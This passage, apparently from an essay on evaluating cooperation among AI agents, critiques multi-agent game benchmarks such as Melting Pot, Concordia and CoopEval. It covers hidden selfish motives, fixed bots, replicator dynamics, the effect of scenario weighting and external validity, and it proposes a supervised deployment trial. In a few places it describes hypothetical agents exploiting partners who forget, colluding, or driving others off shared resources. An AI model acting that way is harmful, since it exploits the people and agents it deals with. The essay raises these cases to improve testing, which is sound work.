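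Repeated play can hide a motive in the same way. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. Suppose a partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. The expected returns are:

- always cooperating: 2 ÷ (1 − δ)
- always defecting: 3 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

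When the probability δ of another round is at least 0.5, cooperating with this partner returns at least as much as defecting, so a purely selfish player cooperates and gets the same return as a player who cares about the partner.

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas, with and without arrangements that reward cooperation. In one-shot games without these arrangements, all the models always defected. They cooperated more when they could respond to a partner's past conduct, delegate their choice to a mediator or sign contracts with payments between players. Contracts and mediation worked best. The models justified most of their decisions at least partly by self-interest.

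These results suggest that the arrangements produced the cooperation, but the instructions gave the models selfish goals, so we can't tell from the experiment what they would do without such goals. In *GT-HarmBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best total in 98% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas told as stories. A tester who removes a sanction must therefore leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, to avoid mistaking an effect of the wording for a change in motive.

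Motives arguably don't matter as long as the conduct is good. Tewolde and colleagues look for arrangements under which even fully selfish agents cooperate, since these don't depend on every developer building a kind agent. This approach is sensible if the arrangement will still be there after deployment. But in their experiments, cooperation based on repetition fell drastically when co-players varied, and a developer who saw only the score with a fixed partner would not expect the drop.

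Different decision rules can also produce similar results. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), language models repeated an experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The researchers picked Llama 4 from nine models because its average cooperation came closest to the human data. As with people, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the agents in 29%. But cooperation rates varied less between individual agents than between people, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17.

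The agents also responded differently than humans did to what their neighbours had done in the previous round. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data, but the decision rules still differed. The behaviour of agents and humans could therefore diverge if their neighbours' behaviour changed, even though their averages had been similar.

### Co-players that never change

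Melting Pot's bots can react within an episode, but they don't learn from one episode to the next. They can't avoid an agent that cheated them before, warn others about it or organise against it, so the agent faces no later penalty for exploiting them. Tešić and colleagues found no trend in the 2023 contest's scores over successive episodes, as one would expect when neither side learns.

The cost of this omission can be large. Suppose a player meets the same partner ten times in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Melting Pot's payoffs, where exploiting a cooperator pays 5, mutual cooperation 3 and mutual defection 1:

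| How the partner responds to defection | Return from always defecting | Return from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets it and keeps cooperating | 50 | 30 |
| Remembers it and defects from then on | 14 | 30 |
| Leaves after the first defection | 5 | 30 |

The exploiter ranks first when its partners forget how it treated them, and last when they remember, whether or not they also warn others. Warnings prevent the exploiter from starting again with someone new.

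Populations also change because people copy or buy the agents that do well. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a selection pressure, and a test with a fixed mix of players misses it. The Concordia protocol's idea of robust cooperation comes from evolutionary game theory, where a pattern of behaviour is stable if non-cooperators can't spread. But its resident scenarios place a fixed minority among the tested agents, and that minority can't grow.

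Replicator dynamics, a standard model of such growth, makes the difference visible. In its simplest form, each type's share of the population is multiplied in every round by the type's average payoff and divided by the average payoff of the whole population. With the one-shot payoffs from *CoopEval* and 90% cooperators at the start, the population develops as follows:

| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
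|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 90% | 78% | 56% | 23% | 1% |
| Average payoff per player | 1.90 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.01 |

If tested in round 0, the group would score within 5% of the highest possible average, 2. The individual players don't change afterwards, but defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in every round, so their share of the group grows.

Selection doesn't always favour defectors. Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics, which made cooperation more frequent when the game included one of their arrangements. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment from 2024 in which language models passed successful strategies on to later generations. Claude's populations kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time, while GPT-4's started at around 70% and declined. These models are long obsolete, but the experiment shows that the first generation's cooperation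 rate can be a poor predictor of later rates.

The advantage of fixed bots is that every agent faces the same test and other researchers can repeat it. Bots that learn would develop differently with each agent, which would make scores harder to compare. Hammond and colleagues warn that many theoretical results rely on the unrealistic assumption that all agents learn in a similar way, so adding one kind of learning bot would not be enough.

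A tester can keep the standard scenarios and add a long series of episodes in which the bots remember individual agents and may refuse to play with them. Some runs should also let the bots share what they remember. The tester should plot returns over time, since an average could hide high early returns followed by a boycott.

### An average over chosen situations

An average score also depends on how many scenarios of each kind the designers included. In *GT-HarmBench*, GPT-5.2 reached the best total in 59% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 31% of Stag Hunts, compared with 18% and 85% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a test of only these two games, GPT-5.2 would come first if more than 57% of the scenarios were Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Gemini would otherwise. Both rankings are valid, but a developer needs the one from a mix of scenarios that matches the situations its agent will face.

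Some comparisons are less fragile. Among the OPRE agents in Clean Up, those trained on their own return led by 0.06 in the scenario with altruists and trailed by 0.66 in the one with free-riders. They would have the higher average only if scenarios like the first made up more than about 92% of the test. Publishing this break-even share alongside a ranking lets readers judge how far to trust the ranking.

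Confidence intervals don't cover the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scenarios. Running more episodes makes the estimate for each scenario more precise but doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Scenarios can also differ in difficulty. Tešić and colleagues point out that a system scoring 30% in one domain and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second, because the tasks there may have been easier. Sparse or duplicated labels, as in the 2023 contest, make it even harder to tell what an average represents.

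The designers also choose which actions are available. In the Dictator Game, one person decides how to divide money with someone who has no say. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of what people consider appropriate in such games, cites earlier research finding that people behave less prosocially when they can take money as well as give it. By the same logic, an agent that looks generous in a game without a beam might use one to drive others away.

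A broad suite and a robust ranking do not establish that the leading agents would also lead in situations outside the suite. Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 250 scenarios, but nobody has a complete list of social situations from which to draw a fair sample. Agapiou and colleagues describe their own overview of the social concepts in Melting Pot as only a rough guide. The organisers of the Concordia contest compared Elo with three other ranking methods and found the same three agents at the top each time. But all four methods used results from the same scenarios, so their agreement is no evidence that those agents would lead in others.

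Most of the Concordia scenarios were also designed to reward cooperation, and the entrants knew this. An agent that cooperates too readily scores better in such a test than it would in one with more hostile partners or more opportunities for collusion.

The tester can narrow the gap by removing one game at a time to see whether the ranking changes, and by weighting the scenarios according to how often the intended users expect to meet similar situations. A second team that hasn't seen the agents could then design new games for the final test.

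### From small games to deployment

Even a well-chosen set of games may fail to predict what agents do in practice. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) compared people's behaviour in several experimental games with their behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour. The later journal version reports that the games explained both kinds of behaviour poorly.

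AI agents might be more consistent than people between test and deployment, since a developer can run the same policy in both, or less consistent, since small changes in a prompt can alter a language model's choices. We can't tell which from the human result, and there seems to be no equivalent published study of agents tested in mixed-motive suites. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues called for studies of how well multi-agent tests and simulations match real deployments.

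Hammond and colleagues list several obstacles to multi-agent evaluation. Test material may have ended up in a model's training data, and test tasks may differ from real uses. Researchers don't yet know all the ways interactions between agents cause harm, so they can't be sure which ones to test. Developers may also need to test their agents together, which commercial secrecy makes difficult. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help coordinate this joint testing.

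By design, only the bots in Melting Pot's scenarios are new to the tested agents. This leaves out part of the difficulty of deployment, where the surroundings and the other agents can change at the same time. An agent that copes with unfamiliar agents in an orchard it knows may not cope with them in a new one. Agapiou and colleagues say that measuring the consequences of real deployments will always be desirable, and they present the suite as a way to consider social effects earlier in development.

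A small game can help a developer find weaknesses before release, even if it doesn't predict deployment exactly. If an agent ruins a shared resource even though it knows the rules, the developer has a weakness to investigate. A good score is weaker evidence, because the agent may have relied on a feature of the game that the real setting lacks.

More realistic simulations could help, but Hammond and colleagues note that they must be faithful enough to predict real behaviour and simple enough to analyse. Since simulating many advanced models is expensive, they suggest training smaller models to stand in for larger ones in a limited domain. However, the results of Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that a substitute can reproduce the average level of cooperation while individuals behave differently. A tester should therefore compare how the two models respond to particular events, as well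 as their overall scores.

The most direct check is to find out whether scores predict behaviour in a limited deployment:

1. Choose a setting that resembles one of the games and allows close supervision, such as agents sharing a company's computing power.
2. Test several agents in the suite and publish predictions about which will use the shared resource responsibly and which will push others out.
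3. Give each agent the same kind of work in the real setting, with limits on how much it can use and a person able to stop it.
4. Record the users' outcomes, harm to anyone outside the trial and the agents' conduct, and compare them with the predictions.

The trial would need more than a handful of agents. With three agents, two unrelated rankings agree perfectly by chance one time in six, and with five agents one time in 120. Versions of the same model would add little, because they probably share the same habits. The trial should also run long enough for users to change their behaviour, and the researchers should repeat it in a second setting before anyone relies on the scores there.
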